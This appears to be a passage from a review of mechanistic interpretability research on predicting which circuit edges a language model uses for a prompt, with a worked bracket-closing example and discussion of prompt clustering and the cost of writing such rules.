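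Gao and colleagues give the best example of such a rule making successful predictions. One of their models has to close a Python list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested. A head in an early layer attends equally to all tokens and so calculates what proportion of them are opening brackets. A later head promotes the double bracket if this proportion is high enough, and otherwise attends to a sink.

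Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two closing brackets. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the value falls to 0.1 and the model should wrongly predict one. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite error. In tests, the complete model made both errors. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. A good average score on short lists would not have revealed these failures.

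Researchers could test other rules in the same way, by predicting the active edges on new prompts and then tracing those prompts. Suppose a rule predicts 100 edges, of which the model uses 90, and the model uses 120 altogether. Then 90% of the predictions are correct, but they cover only 75% of the edges the model uses. Researchers should also change the feature that supposedly activates an edge and check that the edge weakens or moves. Otherwise the rule might only describe something that often occurs alongside the real cause.

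Some tasks may need several rules. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores and then finding a separate circuit for each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, their method put the two variants largely in separate groups. In four of those pairs, different groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The groups are therefore a source of hypotheses. The researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group.

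Wu, Tonin and Cevher propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Prompts within a task then share edges by definition, but this does not help predict which circuit a new prompt will use. With a rule for when each edge is active, one could make that prediction.

Such rules take a lot of work. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. They note that features often carry information in how strongly they are active, so a rule may need numerical thresholds, as the one for brackets does. In ordinary models, backup heads and operations shared among several heads add further conditions. If every new template needs another exception, the rule becomes little more than a list of prompt circuits. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may perform some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.
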